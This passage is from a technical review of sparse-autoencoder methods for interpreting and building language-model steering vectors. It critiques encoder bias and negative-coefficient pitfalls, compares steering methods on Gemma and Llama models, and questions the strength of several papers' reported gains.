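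The last check is to steer with v on prompts unrelated to the source texts. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* uses general instructions, then gives a judge model the steered and unsteered replies and has it infer the concept from the differences. This is a better test than asking whether the steered replies are more formal, because the judge might find a different change, such as longer replies.

A judge can only describe effects that appear in replies to the prompts used. For example, subtracting a refusal direction may not change replies to harmless questions. A judge that has to name a concept may also name one when the text is only damaged, so the researcher should include a few random vectors of the same length and check whether the judge names concepts for those too.

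### Why encoding a steering vector misleads

Passing a steering vector through an SAE's encoder and reading the labels of the active features fails to show what the vector contains, even though the vector has as many entries as an activation. Mayne and colleagues showed why, using a vector for accepting correction computed at layer 14 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B.

They also encoded a vector of zeros. Feature 4888 was the strongest for both the zero vector (89.06) and the steering vector (95.04), and the two shared four of their top five features. If the input is small, the encoder's bias b_enc determines most of the result.

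Scaling the steering vector to the length of an ordinary activation doesn't solve this. The offset that all activations share is strongly negative along feature 4888, and the SAE has learned a bias of about 86 that cancels it. Taking a difference in means removes this offset, so the bias has nothing to cancel, and multiplying the vector by 20 does not restore it.

The second problem is that the encoder cannot give a feature a negative value, and this would remain true even if the encoder had no bias. Of the features that were active on either kind of prompt, 51.2% were more active on the negative prompts. The vector should reduce these features, which would require negative values, but the encoder gives them all a value of zero.

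### A direction with a negative part

Suppose that an SAE has three features with decoder vectors in three dimensions:

- polite phrases, d₁ = (1, 0, 0)
- slang, d₂ = (0, 1, 0)
- tax law, d₃ = (0, −0.82, 0.57)

The last two have a cosine of −0.82. The encoder, which has no bias, takes the dot product of its input with each decoder vector and replaces negative results with zero.

The average formal activation is (4, 0, 0), which the encoder correctly turns into 4 for polite phrases and 0 for the others. The average casual activation is (1, 5, 0). It gives 1 for polite phrases, 5 for slang and 0 for tax law, because the dot product with d₃ is −4.1. Tax law is not active in either set of texts. The difference in means is

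(4, 0, 0) − (1, 5, 0) = (3, −5, 0) = 3d₁ − 5d₂

so the vector adds polite phrases and removes slang. Encoding this vector directly gives:

| Feature | Dot product with (3, −5, 0) | Value from the encoder | True coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite phrases | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Slang | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Tax law | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0 |

The description omits slang, although slang makes up most of the vector. Tax law comes first only because its decoder vector points away from slang. Decoding the values gives 3d₁ + 4.1d₃ = (3, −3.36, 2.34), which has a cosine of 0.87 with the original vector, so the mistake would not show up as a poor reconstruction.

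Mayne and colleagues found such a pair in the real SAE. Feature 14004 was active on the negative prompts and hardly at all on the positive ones, so the steering vector points away from it. The encoder gave feature 14004 a value of zero and instead activated feature 3517, which was rarely active on either kind of prompt. The cosine between the two features is −0.82, as in the example.

They suggest encoding each text's activations before subtracting. In the example, the feature values are (4, 0, 0) and (1, 5, 0), so the difference is +3 for polite phrases, −5 for slang and 0 for tax law. The encoder receives only ordinary activations, and the subtraction can produce negative numbers. However, each difference now includes the errors of two reconstructions.

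### Difference in means in SAE space

Let Δ_j be the average value of feature j on texts with the behaviour minus its average on texts without it. Since the decoder is linear, multiplying each Δ_j by its decoder vector and adding up the results gives

Σ_j Δ_j d_j = v_raw − (mean(e⁺) − mean(e⁻))

where e is the SAE's reconstruction error. A difference in means computed in SAE space is therefore the ordinary difference in means without the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. It can steer better only if that part was harmful, or if the researcher also drops or reweights some of the features.

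*Multilingual Steering by Design* uses all the features. It computes one Δ per language from sentences in 21 languages, then adds αΔ to the feature values at each token. As with fixing a feature's value, most of the terms cancel, so this is the same as adding an ordinary steering vector: h′ = h + αΣ_j Δ_j d_j.

The reported results compare SAEs with each other and with an unsteered prompt, but not with the ordinary difference in means, which would be the natural comparison. At layer 14 of Gemma 2 9B, steering produced a translation in the intended language in 54.4% of cases with an SAE trained on many languages, 52.2% with one trained only on English, and 45.0% with Gemma Scope's SAE. At layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, the rate with Llama Scope's SAE was 0.1%. The paper attributes this to poor separation of languages, due partly to English-heavy training data. But an SAE trained only on English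 reached 60.9% at the same layer, and Llama Scope's translations had almost no overlap with the correct ones. The fixed steering strength of 5 may have been wrong for Llama Scope's SAE and ruined the text.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, use an SAE to compute a steering vector from positive and negative texts. They keep only the SAE features that best distinguish the two sets, raise the values of those features, and reconstruct the activations from them. They then compute the vector from the reconstructions, using a difference in means or a linear probe, and compare it with the same kind of vector computed from the original activations.

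They report that denoising raised success rates by 4 to 16% across six concepts, and the version published in 2026 repeats this claim. These figures are percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B, with 50 prompts per test, so the gains amount to two to eight prompts. One gain in the same results is only 2 points. On Gemma 2 2B, the changes ranged from −2 to +14 points, and several were zero. Denoising seems to help on some concepts, but a success rate near 50% on 50 prompts has a standard error of about 7 points, so "consistently" in the abstract is too strong.

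### Aiming at features in the output

Chalnev and colleagues use the SAE to measure how a vector changes the generated text. They have the model write many short texts with the vector and many without it, feed the finished texts back through the model, and encode the activations with the SAE. They then subtract the average feature values for the texts written without the vector from the averages for the texts written with it. Researchers can use this method on any computed direction. It avoids both problems that Mayne and colleagues found, because the SAE never has to encode the vector itself.

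The results still need interpretation. For the month feature, the feature that increased most has no clear meaning and is active on 45% of tokens. It increased more than three times as much as the next feature, which represents the number two.

Their steering method, SAE-targeted steering, starts from 50,000 vectors and their measured effects. It fits a linear rule that predicts the effects y of any steering vector x:

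y = xM + b

The user then chooses one target feature j. The method returns

s = M_j/‖M_j‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

scaled to length one. Column M_j is the direction that raises feature j fastest according to the rule. The vector b holds effects that the rule predicts whatever the steering vector is, and the second term steers away from them.

*Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (Soo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses example texts to choose several target features instead of one. The method computes Δ from examples with and without the behaviour, then sets it to zero for features that are active on more than 1% of tokens and for those that respond most to the marker at the start of a text. It keeps only the largest positive and negative values that remain, and the same linear rule turns them into a steering vector.

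Soo and colleagues compared the methods on nine topics and tones, such as weddings, London and anger. The base models continued the words "I think", and a judge model rated each text for the target and for coherence. The score is the product of the two ratings, each from 0 to 1:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.220 | 0.273 |
| One SAE feature | 0.140 | 0.227 |
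| SAE-targeted steering | 0.365 | 0.347 |
| Feature-guided additions | 0.470 | 0.398 |

Feature-guided additions did best on eight of the nine targets on the 2B model but on only four on the 9B model, where difference in means did best on anger, Christianity and conspiracy. Soo and colleagues also searched for the best number of features to keep, a step the simpler methods lacked, but this tuning probably doesn't explain all of the large lead over difference in means on the 2B model. Chalnev and colleagues had earlier got similar averages for the first three methods on that model, of 0.217, 0.129 and 0.360.

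The linear rule takes the most work to produce, because collecting its training data is slow and each layer needs its own rule. Soo and colleagues steered only at layer 12 because the public rules for these models cover only that layer.

### Matching how often features are active

Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, ignores how strongly features are active and records only how often. If a feature is active on a share p of the target texts and a share q of the starting texts, the distance between them is

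H((p + q)/2) − H(p)/2 − H(q)/2

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is zero if the shares are equal and about 0.12 if they are 0.6 and 0.2. The method estimates how a steering vector would change every share, then adds features one at a time, choosing whichever most reduces the total distance. It skips a feature that would take the model too far from general text. The inputs are an SAE and two or more sets of texts, and the output is a single steering vector built from, for example, 100 decoder vectors.

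Morise tested this by having Gemma 2 9B ask a question about a given topic. There were seven target types of question, such as questions about causes, evidence or scope, and the prompt did not mention the type. The comparisons were an instruction in the prompt and Morise's own version of the denoising method of Zhao and colleagues. Averaging the reported shares of correct questions gives:

| Method | All seven types | Without questions about scope |
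|---|---|---|
| Information-theoretic design, layer 20 | 0.865 | 0.903 |
| Denoised vectors, layer 20 | 0.858 | 0.875 |
| Information-theoretic design, layer 31 | 0.946 | 0.949 |
| Denoised vectors, layer 31 | 0.884 | 0.932 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.820 | 0.914 |

Much of the lead at layer 31 comes from one type of question. Morise also used the scored replies to pick the best strength and deviation limit for each type. The result shows that the method works, but the evidence that it works better than denoising is weak.

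### Whether features are easier to interpret

Soo and colleagues argue that their method is more interpretable than difference in means because the user can read the list of target features and remove any that look irrelevant. This is an advantage, because a user can't find and remove a concept such as "tax law" by reading the 3,584 unlabelled numbers in a difference-in-means vector. However, the linear rule turns the list into another vector of unlabelled numbers. The list describes the intended effect, so the researcher still has to test whether the vector produces it.

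Feature labels can be wrong, as the detection results in AxBench suggest. Even a correct label can mislead about a feature's effect. For example, a feature correctly labeled "months" makes Gemma write years.

The features that steer best may not have an obvious meaning. In a second experiment, Morise looked for features that make replies to jailbreak prompts safer. Of the ten most influential, four were active on text about dangerous subjects or on phrases such as "I cannot provide a". The other six tended to be active on phrases such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing". A researcher who kept only features with safety labels would have discarded those six.

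Two SAEs trained on the same data can also learn different features, because training starts from random weights and the loss doesn't single out one correct set. Before relying on a feature, a researcher could look for one with a similar decoder vector in a second SAE for the same layer and check whether the two have the same effect.

Some evidence also favours features. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, found that partly suppressing SAE features controlled individual concepts more precisely than intervening in the base model did. Jørgensen and Hansen cite the same paper as finding that features come closer than individual neurons to having a single meaning. But neurons are a weak baseline, because nobody chose them to represent a concept, whereas a researcher computes a direction from texts about one. A more useful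 experiment would show people either a feature's label or a direction's top tokens and texts, and ask them to predict how steering will change the replies to new prompts.
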